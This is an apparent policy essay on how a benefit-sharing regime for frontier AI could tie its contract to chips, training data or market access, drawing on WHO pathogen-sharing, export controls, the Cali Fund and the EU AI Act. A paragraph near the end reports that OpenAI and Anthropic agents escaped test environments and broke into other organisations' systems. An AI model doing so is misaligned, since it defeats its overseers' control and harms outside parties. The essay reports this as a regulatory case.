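A developer that doubles its capacity and retires nothing has g = 2 and r = 0, so it is still waiting for half of next year's chips. A developer that has stopped growing and replaces its chips every five years has g = 1 and r = 0.2, so it is waiting for only a fifth. If its chips lasted three years, it would be waiting for a third.

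Frontier developers have been growing much faster than this. Epoch measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 of them at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. At the start of 2025, OpenAI did not yet have 78% of the computing power it would be using by the end of that year. The world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, 70% of the computing power that will exist a year from any given date has yet to be added.

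Chip sellers will have less leverage when AI developers' growth slows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's compute, but that further growth "would require an economic transformation". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged in 2025 that the United States probably had more leverage over chip buyers than it would have again for years. A regime that spends a decade negotiating, as the members of the seed treaty did, could find itself controlling an input that developers need much less of.

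The growth rate hardly matters for rented compute, because a developer that rents all its chips still needs all of them every day even after it stops growing.

### Conditions that already come with chips

The United States once had something close to a standard contract for chips. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, with public terms that were the same for every company of a given type. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to make the most advanced American chips and models available to anyone "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". A foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027.

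The rule never really came into force. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. In the meantime, the United States went back to negotiating with buyers one at a time.

#### Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf deals

The agreement that most resembles WHO's contracts is between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose ties to China had worried American officials. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the companies signed an assurance agreement that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. It covers security, export controls and checks on customers, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seek damages from G42 through arbitration in London if G42 broke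 its promises.

G42 thus owes its duties to Microsoft under a private contract, while the US government decides whether the chips may leave. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received American licences to ship the equivalent of 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), most of them approved that September. G42 had accepted demanding terms to get American technology, and it has had reason to keep to them because each new shipment needs another licence.

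The deals that President Trump announced in the Gulf in May 2025 were much larger. According to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, the UAE deal included a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal included over $80 billion of investments between Saudi Arabia and the United States. Humain, a new state-backed company, was to get 18,000 chips in its first phase.

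Deliveries depended on licences, which were slower to arrive. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that such a licence could require the buyer to cut its financial ties to American adversaries, meet cybersecurity standards, keep Chinese customers from training advanced models on its chips, ask permission before reselling the chips, and report regularly on where they are. Except for the financial terms, most of these duties resemble what a careful benefit-sharing contract would need to stop a signatory from passing on chips or computing power. They also suggest unrelated concessions, such as ending joint military exercises with China or supporting American positions at the United Nations.

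None of these conditions would send anything to a third country. The United States wanted security and investment at home, and the White House announced that the UAE would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that such announced investment totals often include projects already under way.

The United States has also collected money from chip sales to China. In January 2026 it began considering licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which it had previously refused by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that exporters had to certify that American customers had enough chips, send the exports to an American laboratory for testing and guard against misuse by remote users. The same month, President Trump put a 25% tariff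 on certain advanced chips, including H200s passing through the country on their way to China, and the government kept the revenue. A state that controls an essential input can therefore collect a large share of its value.

#### The rule on renting to Chinese companies

Chinese developers had legally avoided the export controls by renting American chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, a new rule restricted this. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on American technology.

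Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s, less than 0.05% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Operators can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because sites that share work over a network count as one.

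Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The United States is thus using future chip sales as leverage over how data centres use the chips they already have. The rule also requires licences for shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but mostly exempts buyers with American headquarters.

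The effects on developers could be large. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Moonshot's rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but a source there said the rule could delay it until 2027.

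Companies that want the rule relaxed made these forecasts anonymously, within days of the rule. The forecasts are still the best available estimate of how much worse a frontier developer's best alternative is than the input itself. A developer that would otherwise fall six months further behind with every model should be willing to give up a good deal to avoid that.

But there is no contract for Moonshot to sign. The licence rule applies to customers based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so it would still apply to Moonshot if the company promised to share benefits. China would also have to let its companies accept such a contract. In 2025 its regulators discouraged them from buying some of the Nvidia chips whose sale the US government was willing to allow.

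The rule has also been costly for the holders. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Data centres in Asia have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The United States is willing to impose these losses for national security, but it is much less likely to do so to get cheap AI services for other countries.

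### What a developer could do instead of signing

A developer that refused to sign would have several ways of getting compute or making do with less.

#### Its own chips and data centres

According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that comes from chips it designed. A contract attached to Nvidia's sales would therefore barely affect Google. But Google still depends on outside foundries and memory makers, so a regime that included Taiwan or South Korea could reach it through those suppliers.

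A contract attached to rented compute would miss even more developers. Google DeepMind and Meta mostly use their parent companies' data centres, and SpaceXAI uses SpaceX's, so the contract would not bind these three main competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch estimates that the five developers, the largest in America, used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 48%. The contract would also push these two to buy their own hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that both were already considering this, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

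A regime could close this gap by covering both sales and rentals and applying the same terms to developers that own their chips and those that rent them. It would still have less control over owners than over renters, because it could refuse owners only new chips.

Developers could also rent computing power from someone outside the regime. Global AI computing power had reached the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026. If the five largest owners still held 71%, everyone else had nearly 6 million, over three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Much of this belongs to Chinese companies or to small cloud companies that couldn't offer enough in one place for a large training run. But one large owner outside the regime, such as a Gulf state with a five-gigawatt campus, could offer a good alternative to a developer that had been refused access.

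#### Chinese and smuggled chips

Chinese companies are working on nearly every stage of the supply chain. SMIC is catching up with Samsung in contract chipmaking, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). CXMT had 10% of the world market for ordinary working memory in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, as Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make, and the published figures show no share for Chinese companies.

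Smuggling adds to the supply. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. For comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, though the smuggled chips are probably spread over many buyers. Smuggled chips would be much less useful to an American developer, which couldn't hide a data centre full of them from its own government.

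The gap between Chinese and American models gives some idea of how good these alternatives are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best models with freely downloadable weights, most of which are Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. That Chinese developers are still this close after four years of export controls could be taken as evidence that the controls hardly matter. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led group, argues in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that such measures have failed to restrict the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them.

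The conclusion doesn't follow, because Chinese developers were using American inputs. They rented Nvidia chips abroad, bought the weaker versions that the US government allowed, and trained their models on the outputs of American models, a method known as distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using distillation to offset the chip controls. American companies have since made distillation harder, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed their safeguards for part of Z.AI's delay. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

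Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Egan quotes this as evidence that compute still matters. The evidence is fairly persuasive, since Liang had no obvious reason to publicize a weakness.

The four-month gap is therefore a poor guide to what developers could do with Chinese chips alone. The next year or two should give better evidence if the United States enforces the November rule and American companies keep improving their defences against distillation.

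#### More efficient training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Egan cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only 35% as much compute after a year to match its current model.

Suppose a fifth of a developer's chips wear out over a year and it gets no new ones. Each remaining chip does the work of 2.8 chips a year earlier, so the developer can still do about 2.3 times as much effective training as before. That could be enough for a company that needs only a good model for a particular use, so such a company would have little reason to sign.

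A competitor that receives its chips benefits from the same improvements. If its fleet grows by 3.3 times, in line with the world's total, it can do about 9.3 times as much effective training as before, and four times as much as the refused developer. The refused developer may also find fewer improvements of its own, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Efficiency gains make it easier for a company to survive a lack of chips, but to stay at the frontier it needs about as many chips as its rivals.

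### Why partial control may be enough

Under the signing rule, a regime only has to make refusing worse for a developer than signing, not impossible. Even a small disadvantage is expensive in this industry. If a developer that refused to sign could still get all the compute it wanted from other sources at prices 2% higher, a company with OpenAI's budget for 2026 would pay an extra $1 billion a year, about 36 times what all the flu vaccine makers together pay WHO in partnership contributions. Slower deliveries and less reliable suppliers would add to its costs.

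Leaks in the supply chain therefore limit how much a regime can ask for, but they don't by themselves make a modest contract unworkable. Export controls have to meet a higher standard because they are meant to keep a rival from getting a capability at all, so a thousand smuggled chips count as a failure. A contract regime only needs the company to prefer signing, and smuggled chips threaten that if they are cheap and plentiful enough for the company to rely on.

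The sum still depends on p, the chance that the regime would withhold the input. If developers put that chance at one in ten, the limit in this example would fall from $1 billion to $100 million a year. For American developers, p depends almost entirely on the United States, which has never made their access to chips conditional on sharing benefits abroad. A regime without American support could ask the countries that host data centres to impose the condition instead. Malaysia or the UAE could refuse electricity and permits to a developer that had not signed, but the developer could rent data centres in another country, and most host countries are competing to attract developers.

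## Using training data as the condition

Every country has some data, so a regime that can't get American support for a condition on chips might make data the condition instead. Data is also more like a virus sample than chips are, because it comes from particular people in particular places, and a company elsewhere turns it into a product those people may never benefit from. But anyone who has a dataset can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a laboratory has to ship a virus sample.

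### Who holds the data

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, code and images, and then on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The main sources differ in who could refuse a developer and what the developer would do next:

| | Who could withhold it | What a refused developer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Site owners, and network companies that screen their visitors | Copies it already has, or free archives |
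| Licensed archives | Publishers, forums and picture libraries | Rival archives |
| Users' conversations | The developer itself | Paid testers, or users in other countries |
| Government and health records | Ministries, hospitals and insurers | Records from other countries or private companies |
| Data made by other models | Other developers | Its own models, or freely downloadable ones |

Public web text is the largest source of training data and the hardest to withhold. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has copied the web since 2008 and lets anyone download the results. Site owners can still block crawlers, but only from pages that developers haven't already copied. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers, which probably gives it more practical control over web text than any government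 has.

Publishers and forums can charge for archives that crawlers can't reach, or for a promise not to sue. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than 800 times that amount. Google might have paid more if pressed, but it had plenty of other text to train on.

Developers learn from users' conversations what people want from a model and where it fails. A state could withhold these conversations only by restricting the service or what the company may do with its own records. Either restriction would in effect be a condition on market access.

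Developers also generate a growing share of their training data. A model can write a thousand attempts at a mathematical problem, and software can keep the correct ones. States do not control this source, and as it improves, developers need less data from anyone else. That leaves government and health records as the only kind of data that states control directly.

### What happened when sequences replaced samples

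Vaccine research has already gone through a similar change. Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, explains that the SMTA2 covers patients' specimens, viruses and the genetic material that laboratories extract from them, but not the genetic sequence, the string of letters read from that material. Researchers can get sequences free from online databases such as GenBank and GISAID. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used these sequences to start work on vaccines and tests before they could get samples.

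The loophole has done little damage to the influenza scheme so far. Hampton notes that all the major flu vaccine makers had already signed, and they will still owe WHO their doses even if they switch entirely from samples to sequences. Only a newcomer that never needs a sample could avoid the contract. A contract can therefore keep binding companies after they stop needing the input, as long as they sign while they still need it. Frontier developers already have copies of the web, so a regime would have to offer data they don't yet have in exchange for signing.

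Some countries have tried to close the loophole with national laws. Brazil has regulated the use of information about the genetic origin of species since 2015. Hampton expects such laws to produce a patchwork, with companies getting their sequences wherever the duties are lightest. AI developers have the same choice. Japan's copyright law has allowed companies to train on protected works since 2019, with some exceptions, so a developer that dislikes another country's terms can train in Japan.

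Hampton also sees no good way to track a sequence once someone has downloaded it. Many users don't know when they download a sequence whether they will only look at it or develop a vaccine from it, so a contract signed at that point would have to put a price on an unknown use. Strict conditions could also slow urgent research. Hampton concludes that states should stop trading pathogens for vaccines and treat access to each as a separate problem.

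### Whether anyone can tell what a model learned from

AI makes it even harder to trace a product to a sequence. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note for KEI, Love (2026) argues that a model trained on viral sequences doesn't keep them as separate records. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a shared set of numbers, so what the model learns from one sequence overlaps with what it learns from millions of others. Later training on laboratory results changes the same parameters again. If the model then proposes a new vaccine component, nobody can show that one country's sequence caused it, unless the model has memorised that sequence and reproduces it.

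Love has a rival plan to promote, which would make a contract with WHO a condition of selling pandemic products, and so has a reason to stress the weaknesses of tracing. Research on data attribution mostly supports the technical claim anyway. In principle, a researcher can measure how much an item x in a dataset D contributed to some result by training the model twice and comparing a score f for that result:

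contribution of x = f(D) − f(D without x)

Retraining a frontier model to test every training item would take too much compute, so researchers estimate each item's effect on the model with influence functions. Anthropic's researchers used them in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that typical outputs didn't come from memorising a handful of passages.

Even a perfect measurement of each country's contribution could mislead. Suppose ten countries sequence the same outbreak and any one of their datasets is enough to design a vaccine. Removing one country's data changes nothing, so each country's measured contribution is zero, although removing all ten datasets would make the vaccine impossible. Because the datasets overlap, no country has leverage unless all ten withhold their data together.

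A regime would therefore be unwise to base payments on how much each item of training data contributed. WHO doesn't do this for influenza. A vaccine maker that has signed an SMTA2 owes the same share of its pandemic vaccine whether or not it used the virus it received to make the vaccine. A data contract could work the same way if the regime knew who had received the data.

Records can often establish what data a developer trained on. Developers need to know which files they have collected to filter them and remove duplicates. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the content they trained on, including the web domains they used most. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors' claim depended on the downloads, and they didn't have to connect any of the model's answers to a particular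 book. Love objects to a system that depends entirely on tracing, but accepts that WHO could require users to register and could give each sequence a permanent identifier.

The reliability of training records depends on the company that keeps them. An auditor could catch some omissions by planting invented sentences in a dataset and later testing whether a model was trained on them, though this works best if the sentences appear many times in the training data. It would be harder to catch a developer that trained on the outputs of another company's model, because the developer's logs would not list the data used to train that model, even if the other company had used that data under contract.

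### The Cali Fund: a charge without tracing

The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity tried to avoid tracing altogether. In Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, they set up a fund that charges companies for using genetic sequences in general. The convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) states that companies "should" pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year if they exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

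The list of sectors includes medicines, food supplements, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology and laboratory equipment. It also includes information services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". A company in one of these sectors owes nothing if it uses no sequences, directly or indirectly. Public databases and universities don't have to pay. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities, where appropriate.

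The charge applies to a company's whole profit or revenue, so nobody has to work out which products came from which sequences. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) gives the example of Moderna, which would have paid $30 million on $30 billion of COVID-19 vaccine sales. Paying on profits is cheaper for any company with a profit margin below 10%. A frontier AI developer still making a loss could choose this option and pay nothing, so a regime that copied these rates would have to charge on revenue.

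The fund received its first payment nine months after its launch, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025). TierraViva AI, a British start-up, paid $1,000 and called it an "ice-breaker" for hesitant companies. This was still the only payment at the end of 2025. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) records $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee, which left the fund with $997. One other organisation had said it intended to pledge, according to the office's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) described the fund as still "nearly empty" in October 2026.

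Companies blame unclear rules and weak incentives, according to Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on*. They have a point about the rules. A company that pays is supposed to get a certificate that frees it from further claims for that year, but the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Minutes of the meeting* (2026) show that the fund's steering committee was still discussing how certificates should work in April 2026. According to the Third World Network, a group of NGOs complained in August that the fund's paperwork treats payments as donations rather than a way of meeting an obligation.

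Member states had planned to settle the thresholds and rates at their next meeting, in Yerevan in October 2026. The president's draft decision there, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, only reaffirmed the rates as "indicative" and gave a working group until the 2028 meeting to make recommendations. It let the steering committee issue certificates in the meantime but did not settle their legal effect. It also let the committee distribute money before 2028 if the fund reached $150 million. At a rate of 0.1%, companies would need $150 billion in combined revenue to pay in that much.

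The draft also included questions about what counts as "indirect" use and about charging by product or service. Charging by product would require someone to show which products had used sequences, a problem the fund's founders had avoided. But it might seem fairer to a company that uses sequences for only a small part of its business.

Clearer rules would have a limited effect, because a company that doesn't pay can still download every sequence. In the signing rule, p is zero, so a company that cares only about the data has no reason to pay. Flu vaccine makers pay their partnership contributions voluntarily, but they expect to need WHO's laboratories again, whereas the people who run a sequence database don't know who most of its commercial users are. The Cali Fund shows that a regime can calculate a charge without tracing anything, but the regime would still need a way to make companies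 pay.

### India's compulsory licence

India may have found such a condition in copyright law. On 8 December 2025, its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published an eight-member committee's plan to let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, but require them to pay royalties set by law. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the committee rejected an exception for commercial text and data mining, which would have made training free. According to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), it also rejected voluntary licensing, which creators favoured.

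The government would choose a collective body to collect royalties from developers and pass them on to rights holders. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025).

The department gave the public 30 days to comment. The plan was still under debate in May 2026, when *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) analysed it. There is no sign that India has enacted it since.

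Germany introduced a similar charge in 1965, when it became clear that nobody could police home recording. It made manufacturers of recording equipment pay a levy to rights holders, whether or not buyers copied any songs. The levy worked because the state could collect it when the equipment was sold. India's plan also depends on the state's power over sales, but it gives up the power to withhold data, because authors could no longer refuse to let developers use their work.

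One advantage of the plan as a model for a regime is that developers couldn't avoid the royalty by finding another copy of the same text. But India would have to apply the royalty to models trained abroad and sold in India, or developers would train in Japan instead. The plan would pay the money to authors and publishers, so a group of states that wanted AI services or funds for poorer countries would have to add that purpose, and rights holders would probably object to sharing their royalties.

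### What a pool of states could still withhold

States can jointly hold data that AI companies need and still choose not to charge for it, as they have with weather data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 35 states support, produces ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. Google DeepMind, Huawei and Nvidia all trained forecasting models on it. The centre gives ERA5 away, and since October 2025 it has also let anyone reuse its real-time forecast data. Its members still benefited, because the companies published their methods and the centre drew on them for its own AI forecasting model.

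A government would gain little leverage by withholding data in a language with few written texts. A developer that wants its model to speak such a language needs recordings and native speakers, and the government may control the best archive. But refusing the developer would mostly hurt the people who speak the language, who would get a worse model or none. Iceland's government instead worked with OpenAI in 2023, and Icelandic volunteers helped train GPT-4 in their language because they feared that Icelandic would decline if computers couldn't use it. A small language also has little commercial value to a developer, so a pool would need to cover many such languages before its members could ask for much.

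National health records are the best candidate. Few private companies have data to match that of a public health system that has followed most of a population from birth, and the hospitals that hold the records also want the tools a developer could build from them. A health system can also prevent copying by keeping the records in a secure computing environment and requiring the developer to train its model there. The developer then needs permission each time it wants to train on newer records, and the health system can inspect the model before the developer removes it. A standard contract could allow removal on the condition that, for example, the finished product is free to use in every member country.

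England has tried part of this. Researchers trained a model called Foresight on records covering 57 million people, inside the health service's secure environment. The health service paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' organisations objected that they hadn't known about this use of the data. A pool of states would face the same objection in every member country, and the objection would be stronger if the developer were foreign.

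A developer could also buy American records from hospitals and data brokers. These are often patchy because Americans change insurers and doctors, but a company might find them good enough, so the pool could demand no more than the added value of its more complete records. Frontier developers can also build a general-purpose model without any of these records. A health-data contract could therefore give states a share of the medical products that developers make with the records, but little influence over the rest of the developers' business.

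## Using access to markets as the condition

A contract that developers must accept before selling in a country would cover everything they sell there, regardless of who made their chips or where they got their data. It would also suit the states that most want a share of the benefits, since a country without chip factories or useful archives still has customers.

### The proposal in the pandemic talks

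In the talks on the PABS annex, states have mostly tried to extend the influenza model, in which a company owes benefits because it received a pathogen or its sequence. *IGWG 7* (2026), a July statement to negotiators by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes tying the obligation to market access instead. Each member state would let a manufacturer register or sell pandemic products only with "verifiable evidence" of a binding agreement with WHO, even if the manufacturer had never used a virus or sequence from WHO's system.

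Governments would only have to check that a contract existed. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials*, WHO would negotiate the contracts with manufacturers and enforce them. The main terms would come from the Pandemic Agreement. In a pandemic emergency, a manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its output during production. It would donate at least 10% of its output, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The requirement would cover only products for the pathogen in question, so a company selling the same antiviral for another disease would need no contract for those sales.

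Love added a second text in September for international health emergencies that fall short of a pandemic. Manufacturers would still need a contract with WHO to sell, but the contract would give WHO options to obtain supplies instead of a fixed share.

The main argument for the change is that companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere. The virus that causes COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to find, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside WHO's system. Love also argues that conditions on data slow research. Scientists want to combine sequences with clinical records, animal studies and wastewater measurements, which is difficult if each sequence comes with its own terms. A condition on sale would let the data circulate freely and avoid having to trace a product to a sequence.

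Love admits that governments could ignore the obligation, as some put national security first during COVID-19. He says the countries opposing the idea either don't want to enforce the shares or don't believe that others would. But he argues that WHO would still gain considerable leverage if enough countries took part and the institutions that buy vaccines for poor countries also insisted on a contract.

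That answer doesn't deal with the timing. A company applies to register a pandemic vaccine just when a health minister most wants it, and a minister who refused the first working vaccine because the company hadn't signed the contract would be keeping it from the country's own people. The threat to refuse registration is believable only if companies have to sign well before a pandemic, while they still have other products to register.

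### What changes when the product is AI

An AI regime could use almost the same wording: a developer may sell a frontier model, or access to one, in a member state only if it has signed the standard contract. KEI's limit to a single pathogen has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a developer usually sells the same model to banks and hospitals. The condition would probably have to cover all sales of the model.

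Market access does better than chips or data on most of the six questions. A developer always needs customers, and only India can grant access to Indian ones. A state that stays outside the regime can offer a refused developer only its own customers, whereas a single outside holder of chips could sell it all the chips it needed. The states that control market access are also the ones that want the benefits, which was the main thing missing from a contract based on chips.

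Refusing a company access to a market would harm its users, but less than refusing a vaccine would. Several developers sell models of similar quality, so customers of an excluded developer could switch to one that had signed. A developer would also be under pressure to sign, since it would otherwise lose business to its rivals. That pressure would be much weaker if all the leading developers together refused to sign.

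Some sales would escape the condition. A bank with offices in Mumbai and New York could buy its AI service in New York, much as seed companies order samples through their American branches. Individuals could hide their location. A regime can reduce the problem with companies by assigning sales to the places where the employees who use the service work, but this requires honest records from the customer.

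### Certifying countries instead of companies

A state could also make market access depend on whether the developer's home state enforces safety standards. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforce them. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

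Civil aviation is the model for this approach. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the US aviation authority makes its own assessment against the same standards. If a country's supervision falls short, the United States can bar its airlines from American routes, even airlines with excellent maintenance.

The import ban would reach far beyond AI companies. A carmaker that designed its cars with a model from an uncertified country could lose export markets, so its government would face pressure from ordinary industry to join. Customs officers would struggle to check this, since they couldn't tell from a car which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues expect states would need better methods for controlling software.

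A serious disadvantage of certification for benefit-sharing is that it would work only if the United States and China passed laws requiring their developers to share benefits. Until they did, even a developer willing to share would be shut out of the market. With a contract, OpenAI or Alibaba can sign without waiting for its government to pass a law. However, a home state can bind a developer that sells nothing abroad, which a condition on sale cannot do.

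Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should get its certificate only if its own law enforces the trade restrictions, a rule that would fit a contract regime well. Normally each state would rather leave enforcement to others, but under this rule a state that didn't enforce the restrictions would face them itself. A benefit-sharing regime could similarly give benefits only to states that keep non-signers out of their markets, which would answer much of the doubt about KEI's plan.

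The authors warn that such an agreement is harder to start and could unravel if a major market left.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union already sets conditions for selling frontier models. Its AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission (the EU's executive) and assess and reduce serious risks.

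A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Like a standard contract, the code has the same text for every developer, and a senior executive signs it for the company.

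The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews (2025).

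Signing the code mainly saves a company trouble. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, focuses on whether signatories follow the code. A company that hasn't signed must prove compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may get more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and a revised code binds only those that sign it again.

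Meta can still sell in Europe without signing, so its outside option under the signing rule is nearly as good as signing. Signing also adds little burden, because the Act imposes most of the duties anyway. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that developers would accept a contract requiring them to give something away. They do suggest that a regime could usefully put a basic duty on every seller by law, such as a charge on revenue, so that companies that refused the contract would still be bound by it. The contract would then be offered as an easier way to meet that duty.

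#### The powers in force since August 2026

For the first year that these duties applied, the Commission could not punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, require safety measures and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a company can be fined just for ignoring a request for information.

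One of the powers is close to a contract. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, if a developer offers, during talks with the AI Office, to take measures against a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The company proposes the terms itself but cannot later withdraw from them, as it could from the code. The article covers only measures against risks to the EU, so the Commission would need a new law to obtain free AI services for Kenya.

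OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first test. In separate incidents that they disclosed last summer, their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. Both companies have signed the code, so signing it doesn't protect a developer from investigation.

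The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers what happened during testing. A benefit-sharing contract attached to sale could have a similar gap. A developer might keep its best model for itself, use it to discover medicines or improve its own software, and never sell access to it. To cover such internal use, the contract would have to base the developer's duties on the revenue of its whole corporate group.

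Enforcement also takes staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 people in July, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Most states could not afford a staff close to this size. But checking whether a company has signed the contract would cost far less than evaluating a model, and the regime could check once, on behalf of all its members, whether companies are keeping to the contract.

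### What a developer would lose by leaving

A developer that refuses to sign gives up its profit in the member states. Let R be its worldwide revenue, s the share of it that comes from the coalition, and m the margin on those sales. If D is the yearly cost of the contract's duties, staying is worthwhile as long as

m × s × R ≥ D

Suppose that R is 100, of which 20 comes from the coalition, and that the margin is 30%. Leaving costs the developer 6 a year. It stays if the duties cost 2, because it still makes 4, and leaves if they cost 10, because staying would lose it 4. The result depends heavily on the coalition's size:

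| Revenue from the coalition | Profit at stake | Duty costing 2 | Duty costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 20 | 6 | Stays | Leaves |
| 40 | 12 | Stays | Stays |

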